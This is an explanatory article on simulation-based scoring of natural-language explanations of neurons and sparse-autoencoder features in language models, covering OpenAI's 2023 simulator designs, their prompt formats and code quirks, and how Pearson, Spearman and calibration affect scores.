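# Simulation-based scoring of neuron and feature explanations

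## Neurons, features and testing an explanation by prediction

Simulation scoring is a method for testing a written explanation of one small part of a neural network. A language model uses only the explanation and a text to predict how strongly the part responds to each piece of the text. The score measures how well the predictions match the real responses. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Researchers have since applied the method to other components of language models and to models that process images.

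### Tokens, activations and units

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which include whole common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. At each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, layer by layer, to predict the next token. A neuron is a fixed place in the network that produces one of these numbers per token, called its activation. The relevant neurons here are in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position in the text separately, after attention layers have brought in information from earlier positions. GPT-2 XL has 48 MLP layers with 6,400 neurons in each. A neuron "fires" on a token when its activation there is clearly above zero.

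Take a unit with the written explanation "language related to something being groundbreaking". On part of a sentence about a scientific prize, its activations run like this:

| Token | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| in | 0 |
| recognition | 0 |
| of | 0 |
| his | 0 |
| seminal | 3.39 |
| contributions | 0.12 |
| to | 0 |
| bi | -0.01 |
| oph | 0 |
| ysics | 0 |

The model receives "Biophysics" as three tokens. In another text, about nuclear fuel, the activation stays near zero until the word "pioneering", where it reaches 2.15. The explanation seems to fit these two texts.

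Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short phrase covers everything one responds to. Researchers have therefore looked for better units than single neurons. The activations of a whole layer at one token form a long list of numbers, and a direction is a weighted mixture of those numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns many directions from a model's activations and is trained to rebuild the list at each token from only a few of them. Each learned direction is a feature, and its activation is the amount of that direction present at the token. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats neurons and sparse-autoencoder features as the two usual objects of study. The difference hardly matters for scoring, because both give one number per token, so "unit" can refer to either.

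### Who gets to see what

Simulation-based scoring uses models in three roles. The subject model is the one under study, and it processes text to produce the true activations. The explainer writes the explanation, and the simulator uses it to predict the activations. In OpenAI's original work, GPT-2 XL was the subject, and GPT-4, a far larger model, was both the explainer and the simulator.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's pipeline. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For a given neuron, it then picked the five excerpts containing the highest single activations. (Course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, give these counts as 50,000 and 20 instead of 60,000 and five.) The explainer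 received those excerpts as a list of tokens and their activations, and replied with a short description. The simulator received only that description and a new excerpt without activations, and predicted an activation for each token. The last step was to compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall perfectly in step and 0 when they have no linear relation.

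The design separates the explainer from the simulator because the explanation is meant to be the only channel between them. The explainer has information about the unit that the simulator lacks. If the simulator then predicts the unit's activations well, the explanation has presumably conveyed something true about the unit, though some of the simulator's success may come from its own knowledge of language.

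Earlier work on vision networks didn't need a model to read the explanation. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes how researchers matched neurons to concepts such as planes or fur. A separate image-segmentation model marked where each concept appeared, and the researchers calculated how far those regions overlapped with the regions where the neuron responded strongly. This works if the candidate explanations come from a fixed list of concepts and a detector exists for each. There is no ready-made detector for "language related to something being groundbreaking", so a person or a model has to read the phrase and decide which words it covers.

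### Plausible explanations that predict badly

An explainer usually works from the few texts that activate the unit most strongly, and it is easy to find a theme in so few texts. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of such units, shows an explainer's full reasoning for one sparse-autoencoder feature of Google's Gemma 3 12B model. The top ten texts are all titles, including *The Importance of Being Earnest*, *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *A Brief History of Time*, and the resulting explanation is "famous titles and their continuation".

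That explanation sounds right, but it gives no hint that "Importance", "Kill" and "Brief", where the feature peaked, matter more than "Earnest" or "Time". The explainer also repeatedly described the peak tokens as the first words of titles, which is wrong in all ten cases. One of the ten texts, *A Zebra in Lion Country*, is not obviously famous. Someone skimming the list would probably accept the explanation, but they would quickly find how much it leaves unspecified if they had to write down an activation for every token in a new paragraph.

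An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that works on automated explanations, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers many places where the feature is inactive, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". Both would look reasonable next to a few top excerpts.

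Real explanations contain these errors too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) generated sentences to test the explanations of 300 of OpenAI's best-scoring neurons. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. One explained as colour words fired on "violet" but not on "magenta". Across the 300, the neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only half of the phrases on which the neurons fired. All 300 explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, so they had already passed one prediction test on a small sample of text. Testing an explanation by prediction is better than accepting it because it sounds plausible, but the choice of text clearly matters.

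Human ratings can't safely replace simulation scores. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, five of the authors rated GPT-4's explanations against displays of the neurons' activations, with averages between 4.3 and 4.4 on a five-point scale. Simulation scores for GPT-4's explanations of neurons from the same pool averaged about 0.22. The two scales aren't comparable, and the simulator was GPT-3.5, a weaker model than OpenAI had used, which may explain some of the low scores. Still, an informed reader can rate an explanation highly even when it leaves most of the variation in activation unpredicted.

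### Prediction as a test, before 2023

The idea that an explanation is good if it lets someone predict behaviour is older than language-model explainers. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability by a "you'll know it when you see it" standard, and proposed concrete tests to replace it. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say what would have to change to get a different one. They classed an existing test, from Chang and co-workers' 2009 study of topic models (programs that sort words into themes), as forward simulation. Evaluators in that study had to spot the word that did not belong in a topic, according to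 *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019).

The general property became known as simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they ran what is probably the most careful of the early human studies. They noticed that several previous tests were too easy. Some used the same items for explaining and for testing, so the explanation could reveal the answer. None compared people's performance with explanations to a baseline in which they saw the same examples without explanations.

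Their forward test fixed both problems. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's outputs on the same new inputs again. The change in accuracy is the effect of the explanations. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs between those the model got right and those it got wrong, because otherwise participants could do well by ignoring the model and answering the questions themselves.

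The study collected over 2,100 responses from 32 trained undergraduates, and most of the five explanation methods showed no clear benefit. LIME, which lists the input features that weigh most in a simple local approximation of the model, raised participants' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on tabular personal data used to predict income. No method gave a statistically clear gain on movie reviews. Participants' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them, which fits the later experience with neurons.

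### Replacing the person with a model

People are too slow and expensive to make the predictions for a whole model. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's scoring used ten excerpts per neuron. At 64 tokens per excerpt, that requires 640 predictions for one explanation and nearly 200 million for all of GPT-2 XL.

Researchers had used models in place of people to test explanations before 2023. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) follows earlier work by Pruthi and co-workers. It trains one "agent" model with explanations and another without, and takes the difference in their accuracy as the value of the explanations. Cunningham and Wagner tested neuron explanations in *AutoInterpret*, a hackathon project that OpenAI's release soon made obsolete. They had GPT-3.5 propose a yes-or-no condition on the text and then judge whether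 various texts met it. The answers correlated significantly with the neuron's activation for perhaps one neuron in 20. OpenAI's method is more demanding because the simulator must make a graded prediction at every token, and the simulator needs no training on the unit in question.

Simulation scoring has a language model predict a number inside the model being explained, whereas the human studies had people predict a model's final output, usually a class label. The original motive for simulatability was human understanding, but a simulation score measures how useful an explanation is to a particular language model. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, evaluations without people rely on a proxy, and they recommend such proxies mainly where human experiments have already validated them. OpenAI did some of this validation and, according to Atkinson and Feucht, found that people preferred the higher-scoring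 explanations. The check also addressed the worry that an explainer might pass information to the simulator in a form that only models can use.

A language model also already has some of the information that the explanation is supposed to supply. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for scoring explanations of classifiers, uses a language model instead of a human as the simulator. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) re-ran and extended it in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They gave the simulator a task description and the names of the classes, with no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour. It still predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time on several datasets, on test sets where always giving the true label would score 50%. Adding explanations helped three of the four simulators they tried, but only slightly. They think the simulators mostly solved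 the classification task themselves, but note that this doesn't prove the explanations went unused.

It is unclear how far this carries over to neurons. A neuron's activation has no "true label" that a simulator could work out on its own, but the simulator may still reasonably guess that the neuron is more likely to fire on "seminal" than on "of", whatever the explanation. Hase and Bansal's study measured the gain over a baseline without explanations, which would have subtracted the benefit of such a guess. A raw simulation score is a single correlation with no baseline subtracted.

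### Where a unit fires and what it does

A high simulation score is evidence that the explanation predicts where the unit fires on text like that used for scoring. As OpenAI said in its announcement, the score doesn't show what the unit does to the model's output. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would get the same score in either case. OpenAI also warned that high-scoring explanations might fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they describe only a correlation.

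An explanation that predicts only a neuron's strongest activations may not account for most of the neuron's influence. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) finds that a neuron's effect on the network's output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs, including the many that activate it only weakly.

Researchers have to intervene on a unit to find out what it does. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses. One of their example tasks uses the prompt "The year after Y is", with different years in place of Y. They replace the activation of a supposed "years" neuron with its value from a run on another year, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. For the explanations they tested this way, they found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role suggested.

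Conversely, a unit's effect can be known even when its activations show no obvious pattern. Cunningham and Wagner tried to rediscover a neuron in GPT-2 Large that other researchers had linked to the model's choice of "an" over "a". In made-up sentences about fruit falling from trees, the neuron was usually more active when the fruit's name began with a vowel. They could barely see this pattern in the ordinary texts that activated the neuron most, and doubted that GPT-4 would see it either, though they acknowledged that their corpus may have been too small. An explainer working from those texts would have been unlikely to find the neuron's role.

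## May 2023: how OpenAI's simulator predicts activations

A simulator has to return a number for every token, but a language model produces text. Most of the design of OpenAI's simulator is about getting usable numbers from the model efficiently enough to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons. According to the credits Bills and colleagues published with their results, William Saunders devised the simulation and scoring method and first implemented it. Steven Bills created the open-source version.

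OpenAI's code contains three simulators. One-at-a-time simulation sends the model a separate prompt for each token, while all-at-once simulation covers a whole excerpt with one prompt. Both take their predictions from the probabilities that the model assigns to different numbers. The third simulator instead has the model write the numbers out.

### A scale from 0 to 10

Raw activations have no common scale, so a simulator given only the explanation "language related to something being groundbreaking" can't predict that the neuron reaches 3.39 on "seminal" rather than, say, 12. The code therefore expresses all activations in its prompts as whole numbers from 0 to 10.

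The prompts contain solved examples, which are other neurons with their explanations and activations. For each of these neurons, the code finds the highest activation in the example excerpts, sets it to 10 and scales the rest in proportion. Negative activations become 0. The excerpt about the biophysics prize is one of the example excerpts. The activation of 3.39 on "seminal" becomes 10, and the 0.41 at the end of "Founding", later in the excerpt, becomes 1. The 0.12 on "contributions" becomes 0, as do the activations on the rest of the 76 tokens.

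Activations in all of a neuron's excerpts are scaled by the same maximum. For example, a neuron explained as "phrases related to community" has an activation of 2 on the end of "togetherness" in one excerpt and 2.84 on "this" in "all in this together" in another. On the 0–10 scale, the 2 becomes 7, even though it is the highest activation in its excerpt.

On this scale, an activation at 3% of the maximum looks the same as no activation, so the examples teach the simulator to treat weak activations as zero. The advantage is that each possible answer is a single token, so the probability that the model assigns to "7" as the next token is the probability of the answer 7. An answer like "3.39" would take several tokens, and the code would have to combine their probabilities.

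### Instructions and solved examples

The all-at-once prompt opens with a short instruction to predict how a neuron will fire on each token of a short document. The instruction describes each neuron as looking for some particular thing in the document and states that most activations will be 0. The statement about zeros is useful information about neurons in general, and the simulator receives it regardless of the explanation.

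The original version of the prompt then gives three solved examples: the neuron for phrases about community, one for "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'" and one for "words related to physical medical conditions". Each has two excerpts, mostly fragments in the style of film reviews. After these, the prompt introduces the new unit as neuron 4, gives its explanation and lists the tokens of the new text.

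The examples show the simulator activation patterns that explanations tend to leave out. The medical neuron has an activation of 10 on "arrest" in "cardiac arrest" and 0 on "cardiac". In "vertigo", which GPT-2's tokeniser splits into "vert" and "igo", it fires only on "igo". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a neuron can't respond to a whole phrase until the phrase is complete. A simulator that had only the explanation might well predict activation on both "cardiac" and "arrest".

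Explanations are imperfect. For example, the neuron for verbs ending in "ing" fires strongly on "escaping", as its explanation predicts, but it also has an activation of 4 on the following "the", which the explanation doesn't account for.

The examples are long because each token is on its own line, followed by a tab, a number and a line break. This makes the list roughly four times as long, in tokens, as the text itself. OpenAI's developers later wrote a second set of examples, which includes the groundbreaking neuron, but had to disable one excerpt, about "pioneering" work on nuclear fuel, because it sometimes made the prompt too long for the model to process at once.

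### From probabilities to a prediction

At each position in a text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. OpenAI's interface could return the most likely tokens with the logarithms of their probabilities (log-probabilities). The simulator requests the top 15 tokens, keeps only those that are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The predicted activation is the expected value, which is the average of these numbers weighted by their rescaled probabilities.

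Suppose that the model assigns 0.63 to "0", 0.18 to "5" and 0.09 to "10", and that no other number is among the top 15. The three probabilities add up to 0.90, so the code divides each by 0.90:

| Number | Probability | After rescaling | Number × rescaled probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

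The predicted activation is the expected value, 2.0, even though the most likely single answer is 0 and the model gives no weight to "2". Using the expected value is useful because a simulator's predictions are often uncertain. For example, the explanation "language related to something being groundbreaking" might or might not cover "outstanding". The most likely single answer would be 0 for both "outstanding" and "of", but the expected value is higher for "outstanding", which is the more plausible match.

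The expected value doesn't show how certain the prediction was, since a model that was sure of "2" would also produce 2.0. The code stores the full set of probabilities with each expected value, so a later analysis could separate confident predictions from uncertain ones.

The scale has eleven numbers and the list has 15 places, which leaves four places for other tokens. If more than four other tokens are on the list, some numbers drop out of the calculation. The effect is usually negligible when numbers hold most of the probability, but it can matter when they don't. If all the numbers together hold only 5% of the probability, a "10" with a probability of 0.1% makes up a fiftieth of that share, and leaving it out lowers the prediction by up to 0.2.

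### One prompt per token

In one-at-a-time simulation, the model predicts one token's activation per prompt. After the solved examples, the prompt contains the new explanation and the text up to and including that token, as ordinary running text. It then repeats the token on its own, with a request for its activation in that context. The model replies with a single token, and the code computes the expected value from the top 15 candidates for that reply.

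The simulator has no access to text after the token whose activation it is predicting. The same is true of the neuron, because GPT-2's activation at a token can't depend on later text. At "bi", the first piece of "biophysics", neither has access to the rest of the word, and "bi" could start many words.

This design is inefficient because each of the 640 predictions for one explanation needs its own call, and each call repeats the instruction and all the solved examples.

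The released code also seems to contain a mistake. Just before the real question, the prompt includes one solved example in the single-token layout, with a text and activation from another neuron. The code should label this example with that neuron's explanation, but it inserts the explanation being tested, so the prompt pairs that explanation with an unrelated text and activation. The other examples have the right labels, so the effect may be small, but it would be worth checking before relying on this version.

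### All tokens in one pass

All-at-once simulation needs one call per excerpt, so ten excerpts take 10 calls instead of 640, and all of GPT-2 XL takes about 3 million. This works because a language model computes next-token probabilities at every position in its prompt, even where the prompt already contains the next token. The code lists the new text one token per line, with the word "unknown" in every activation slot. It requests no generated text, only the top 15 candidates at each position in the prompt. At each slot, it ignores the "unknown" and reads the probability the model assigned to each number.

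The difficulty is getting the model to assign sensible probabilities to numbers. If every slot in the solved examples contained a number, the predictions might work for the first few slots of the new text. But after a dozen slots with "unknown", the most likely prediction would be another "unknown", and the probability left for numbers might mean very little. Putting "unknown" in every slot of the examples would be worse, since no example would show a number in that position.

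OpenAI's solution was to have the solved examples start with "unknown" and switch to real values partway through. The biophysics excerpt, for example, switches after seven tokens:

| Token | Activation slot |
| --- | --- |
| The | unknown |
| editors | unknown |
| of | unknown |
| Bi | unknown |
| opol | unknown |
| ym | unknown |
| ers | unknown |
| are | 0 |
| delighted | 0 |
| ... | ... |
| his | 0 |
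| seminal | 10 |
| contributions | 0 |

The switch from "unknown" to numbers comes at different points in different excerpts. In the original set, it comes after 10 and 3 tokens for the first neuron, after 5 and 20 for the second, and after 0 and 10 for the third. A number could therefore follow a run of "unknown" of any length in the new text, but none ever does. The developers describe this in a comment as a way to cheat.

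The word "unknown" may still hold most of the probability at a slot. In principle, this doesn't affect the prediction, because rescaling removes the share held by "unknown". If "unknown" had 91% in the worked case above, and "0", "5" and "10" had 6.3%, 1.8% and 0.9%, the prediction would again be 2.0. In effect, the code computes the expected value at the slot, assuming a number appears there.

The solved examples could bias the answer to that question. In all six original excerpts, the first number after the switch is 0, as most activations are. In the new text, the simulator predicts every activation as if it were the first number after the switch, so the examples could push all predictions towards 0. Reducing every prediction by the same proportion would not harm a score based on correlation, but flattening some peaks more than others would.

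The predictions don't depend on one another, because the earlier slots contain "unknown" instead of the simulator's earlier predictions. As in the one-at-a-time version, each prediction uses only the text up to that token. But the simulator has to read that text with a tab and the word "unknown" after every token, which is much less natural than running text.

### Writing the numbers out

All-at-once simulation depends on an interface that returns probabilities for the prompt's tokens. According to a comment in one version of the code, OpenAI's production interface no longer returned log-probabilities, and the developers were working on a simulator that didn't need them.

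Another version of the code includes such a simulator. Its prompt shows each solved excerpt twice, first as a list of tokens with blank activations and then with the activations filled in. For the new unit, the prompt gives the explanation and the list with blanks. The model must copy every token exactly and write a whole number from 0 to 10 after each one.

This again takes ten calls for ten excerpts, but each call is slower because the model's reply has to contain the whole excerpt plus its numbers. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it has to generate a reply one token at a time.

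The predictions also differ because the code gets only one written number per token, without probabilities. In the worked example, a model that always wrote its most likely answer would write 0, and the less likely answers that raised the prediction to 2.0 would have no effect.

Each number also becomes part of the model's input for the next one. This may help if an explanation describes something like "the first mention of a name", because the input includes any mark the simulator has already given an earlier mention. But it can also spread mistakes, since a model that wrongly gives one adjective a 10 may go on to mark similar adjectives.

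The simulator also sees the whole excerpt before it writes anything, including the text after each token. It could give "bi" a high activation because the word turns out to be "biophysics", although the neuron has no access to the rest of the word. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how much the later text matters, using a commercial model called Jev that chooses from fixed answer options. On 100 of OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored 0.185 with the whole excerpt and 0.182 with only the text up to each token, and the two sets of predictions had a median correlation of 0.95. This suggests that seeing the later text makes little difference, but Jev judges each token in a separate question, so the result doesn't cover the effect of earlier answers on later ones.

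According to its documentation, this simulator uses a temperature of 0, which means the model always picks its most likely next token and repeated runs should agree. But the request in the code doesn't set a temperature, so the actual value depends on a default elsewhere in the software.

### Miscopied text

The simulator can make mistakes when it copies the text, so the code checks each line of the reply against the original token. If any line differs, or if the number of lines is wrong, the code discards the whole reply and predicts 0 for every token in the excerpt. This would happen if the model corrected a misspelling while copying, or if its reply was cut off at the 1,000-token limit. An invalid number, such as 11 or 4.5, sets only its own token's prediction to 0.

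A zero from a failed copy is indistinguishable from a real prediction of 0. It is correct if the neuron is inactive on the excerpt, but if the neuron fires, the copying error counts against the explanation.

The last token of an excerpt gets a prediction of 0 even when the model copies the excerpt perfectly. The code has the model end each line with a rare character and a line break, and splits the reply wherever this pair occurs. But it first removes the line break at the end of the reply, which leaves the rare character attached to the last number. That number then fails the check for a whole number from 0 to 10, and the code records a 0 instead. This affects only one prediction in a 64-token excerpt, so it will rarely matter much unless the excerpt ends on the unit's strongest token.

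### Mismatched tokens

In all-at-once simulation, the model doesn't have to copy anything, but the code still has to find the activation slot for each of the subject model's tokens. This is tricky because the simulator may divide the text into tokens differently. Several workarounds in the code deal with this kind of problem, and Bills and colleagues thank Cathy Yeh in their acknowledgements for noticing "tokenization concerns".

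The simulator's tokeniser can split a token further without causing harm. For example, GPT-2's "ysics" might reach the simulator as two pieces. The code works backwards from the slot, joining pieces until they cover the original token, and then reads the probabilities at the slot as usual. It does the same when a tokeniser has cut a single character, such as an emoji, into several bytes.

Line breaks cause some predictions to be lost. The prompt starts a new line for each token, so a token that is itself a line break comes directly after another line break. The simulator's tokeniser may merge the two into one token. The model then doesn't receive the original token in its proper form, and the code records a prediction of 0 for it.

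For most units, predicting 0 on line breaks is correct anyway. But for a neuron that fires at the ends of paragraphs, the simulator would predict 0 on many of the tokens where the neuron is most active. The explanation "line breaks between paragraphs" could then be entirely correct and still score very badly, and rewording it wouldn't help.

Tabs are a problem because the prompt also uses a tab to separate each token from its activation. If the text contains a tab, the tokeniser may merge it with the separator. The code will then fail to find the slot, and its list of expected tokens will no longer match what it finds in the prompt. The code checks for such mismatches and would stop with an error. Program code often contains tabs, so units that respond to code are the most likely to be affected. The developers left a note suggesting a separator that never occurs inside a longer token. They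 did something similar in the simulator that copies text, where the rare character marks the ends of lines.

### No number among the likely tokens

The read-out also requires at least one number to appear among the most likely tokens at every slot. Chen tested this in 2026 by running the all-at-once prompt on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. Chen had decided in advance to use the top 20 tokens at each slot, five more than OpenAI's code requests. In a trial run on 100 of OpenAI's excerpts, 21 failed because some slot had no number among those 20 tokens.

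The model followed the format in nearly every slot, but each excerpt contains many slots, and a single bad one was enough to fail the excerpt. If slots failed independently and each excerpt had 64 of them, a failure rate of about one slot in 270 would produce this proportion of failed excerpts.

Chen then raised the limit to the top 100 tokens for the full run. Of 11,590 excerpts, 88 (less than 1%) still failed. Chen dropped these rather than filling the gaps with zeros. Every unit kept at least nine of its ten excerpts.

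OpenAI's code would have handled the same slots differently. When it finds no number among the top 15, it computes an expected value of 0 from the empty list of probabilities and continues without a warning. A slot with no number in the top 20 can't have one in the top 15, so at least 21 of Chen's 100 trial excerpts would have contained such a zero. This wastes less data than dropping a whole excerpt, and most tokens have an activation near 0 anyway. But the failures may not be random. If a model strays from the format mainly on unusual tokens, and a unit fires on those same tokens, the zeros would fall where they distort the score most. There is no reason to think that GPT-4 failed as often as a model with 8 billion parameters, and Chen notes that OpenAI's release includes GPT-4's prediction for every token, so others can check.

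The larger limit made the run inefficient. It took 2 hours and 10 minutes on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor, which was busy only 4.6% of the time on average. Most of the remaining time went to sorting through the top 100 tokens at every position of every prompt on the CPU. Chen points out that someone with access to the model's weights can skip this step and read the values for the eleven numbers directly at each slot. No numbers would then be missing, since a model assigns some probability to every token in its vocabulary. The cut-off at 15 or 20 tokens comes from the software that serves the model, so a simulator that runs on open weights doesn't need it.

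## May 2023: turning predictions into a score

For ten excerpts of 64 tokens each, the simulator returns 640 predictions between 0 and 10. The 640 true activations are on the unit's own scale, where the peak might be 3.39 for one neuron and 40 for another. OpenAI compares the two lists using the Pearson correlation (r), which measures how closely they follow a straight-line relation and doesn't depend on the scale of either.

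### Pooling the tokens

Let aᵢ be the true activation on token i and âᵢ the prediction for it. A bar marks an average over all scored tokens.

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The top line grows when above-average predictions fall on tokens with above-average activations. The bottom line keeps the result between -1 and 1. Here is the calculation for four tokens, where the average activation is 2 and the average prediction is 1.75:

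| True activation | Prediction | True minus average | Prediction minus average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | -2 | -1.75 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 1 | -2 | -0.75 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 4.25 | 25.5 |
| 0 | 0 | -2 | -1.75 | 3.5 |

The products add up to 34. The squared differences add up to 48 for the true activations and 24.75 for the predictions, so r = 34 / √(48 × 24.75), or about 0.99. Three quarters of the 34 comes from the one token on which the unit fires.

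OpenAI's code puts the tokens of all excerpts into one list before it computes r. Averaging a separate correlation for each excerpt would give a different result, and sometimes an undefined one. Suppose a second excerpt has true activations of (0, 0, 0, 0) and predictions of (0, 0, 5, 0). The true activations don't vary, so the denominator of r is zero and the excerpt has no correlation of its own. In the pooled list of eight tokens, the incorrect prediction of 5 lowers r from 0.99 to 0.73. Pooling also means that a simulator can raise its score by predicting which excerpts are active overall, even if its predictions for the tokens within them are imprecise.

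The pooled score can also be undefined. If a simulator predicts 0 for every token of every excerpt, the correlation can't be computed, and the code can return no score rather than a score of 0. Chen recomputed the pooled correlation for 400 neurons from GPT-4's stored predictions and matched OpenAI's published scores up to rounding error, so the published scores follow this formula.

### Scale, offset and curvature

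Adding 3 to every prediction in the example gives (3, 4, 9, 3). The average also rises by 3, so the differences from it stay the same and r is still 0.99. Halving every prediction gives (0, 0.5, 3, 0), which halves both the numerator and the second factor in the denominator, so r again doesn't change. Multiplying by a negative number would reverse the sign of r.

A curved transformation changes the spacing between predictions, which usually changes r. In Chen's example, the true activations and the predictions are both (0, 1, 2), so their correlation r is 1. Squaring the predictions gives (0, 1, 4), which keeps their order but lowers r to 0.961. In the four-token example, squaring instead raises r to almost exactly 1, because the predictions become (0, 1, 36, 0) and the false alarm shrinks relative to the peak.

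A simulator that predicts 5 for a moderate match and only 6 for a perfect one will score lower if the unit fires far more strongly on the perfect match.

### Calibration and explained variance

Calibration converts predictions on the 0–10 scale into estimates of the real activations. The simplest version multiplies every prediction by one number and adds another, with both numbers chosen to minimize the total squared error. For the four tokens, this means multiplying by 1.37 and subtracting 0.40, which gives calibrated predictions of about (-0.40, 0.97, 7.84, -0.40).

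The squared errors of these predictions add up to 1.29. If every prediction were the average activation, the squared errors would add up to 48, which is the total variation to explain. The calibrated predictions therefore leave 2.7% of the variance unexplained and explain the other 97.3%, which equals r². After the best linear calibration, the explained share of the variance always equals r², so a score of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of the variance, 0.8 to 64%, and 0.16 to less than 3%.

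Raw predictions can do much worse than r² suggests. Before calibration, the predictions in the example explain 90% of the variance. Multiplying them by four gives (0, 4, 24, 0), with squared errors that add up to 272, far worse than always guessing the average. The correlation is 0.99 in both cases. A simulation score measures how good the predictions could be after someone with access to the true activations put them on the right scale.

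OpenAI's code can calibrate predictions, but as Chen points out, this doesn't change the correlation score as long as the fitted multiplier is positive. The code treats correlation as the preferred score but also has fields for two measures that depend on scale. One is the explained variance of the predictions as they stand, and the other uses absolute errors instead of squared ones.

### Pearson or ranks

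The Spearman correlation is the main alternative. It replaces each number with its rank, gives tied numbers the average of their ranks, and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Only the order of the predictions matters, so squaring them would not change the score.

Consider 640 tokens on which a feature has an activation of 30 once, 3 ten times and 0 everywhere else. One simulator finds only the strongest token. Another finds all eleven active tokens but predicts the same value for each:

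| Predictions | Pearson | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 on the strongest token, 0 elsewhere | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 1 on all eleven active tokens, 0 elsewhere | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Pearson correlation squares each activation's difference from the average, so the single activation of 30 accounts for about nine tenths of the variance. If a neuron has one unusually high activation, an explanation of that peak alone can get a high score. Spearman correlation uses only the rank of each activation, so the peak counts just as the highest value, and a simulator scores better if it predicts when the feature is active.

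Spearman correlation can be misleading when an excerpt has many zeros. The predictions in the table tie at exactly 0, but an expected value rarely will, because it is a weighted average of several possible answers. Suppose a 64-token excerpt has one active token, and the simulator gives that token by far the highest prediction and the other 63 slightly different values, such as 0.011 and 0.012. The Pearson correlation is almost 1, but the Spearman correlation is 0.21 because those meaningless differences spread the 63 inactive tokens over 63 ranks. The problem is worse for GPT-2 neurons because their activations also vary slightly around zero (such as the -0.01 on "bi" in the biophysics excerpt), and the order of these small variations counts as much as the order of the peaks.

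On Chen's 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had a mean Pearson correlation of 0.160 and a mean Spearman correlation of 0.083. The choice of correlation measure also affects which simulator looks better. Jev, the commercial model that picks from fixed answer options, had a clearly higher Pearson correlation than GPT-4, at 0.197, but a slightly lower Spearman correlation, at 0.074. When Chen gave Jev four answer levels instead of ten, GPT-4's advantage in Spearman correlation was statistically significant.

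Chen kept Pearson correlation as the main measure, as does *Rethinking Crowdsourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, a later study that replaces the simulator with paid raters. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, used ranking instead, though not Spearman correlation. They object that when a feature has one extreme activation and the evaluator divides everything by the maximum, clearly different activations get the same label. They show a language model the explanation and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high range of the feature's activations, and ask it to order the texts by activation. This avoids ties because the three texts in each question have distinct activation levels. The model got the full order right a little over 60% of the time on average, compared with one time in six for random guessing.

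For 80 artificial features, they also compared the correct explanation with one that swapped the feature's strong and moderate activations. Their ranking method scored the correct explanation higher in all 80 cases. Predicting the activation in fixed intervals, as OpenAI's simulator does, did so in 67, and methods that only predict whether the feature fires did so in at most 22. So graded predictions capture information that yes-or-no answers miss, even on the scale that Zhang and Wang criticise.

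### Broad and narrow explanations

EleutherAI's *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* argues that simulation scoring favours broad explanations. For example, a simulator that marked every "stop" could still achieve a high correlation with the activations of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

The formula itself gives precision and recall about equal weight when a unit is either on or off, is rarely on, and the simulator predicts either 0 or 1. Precision is the share of predicted tokens on which the unit fires, and recall is the share of firing tokens that the simulator finds. In this case, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall. For example, if a unit fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and those are a quarter of all uses of "stop", marking every "stop" gives a precision of 0.25, a recall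 of 1 and a correlation of about 0.5. An explanation that covered only a quarter of the firing tokens, with no false alarms, would also get about 0.5.

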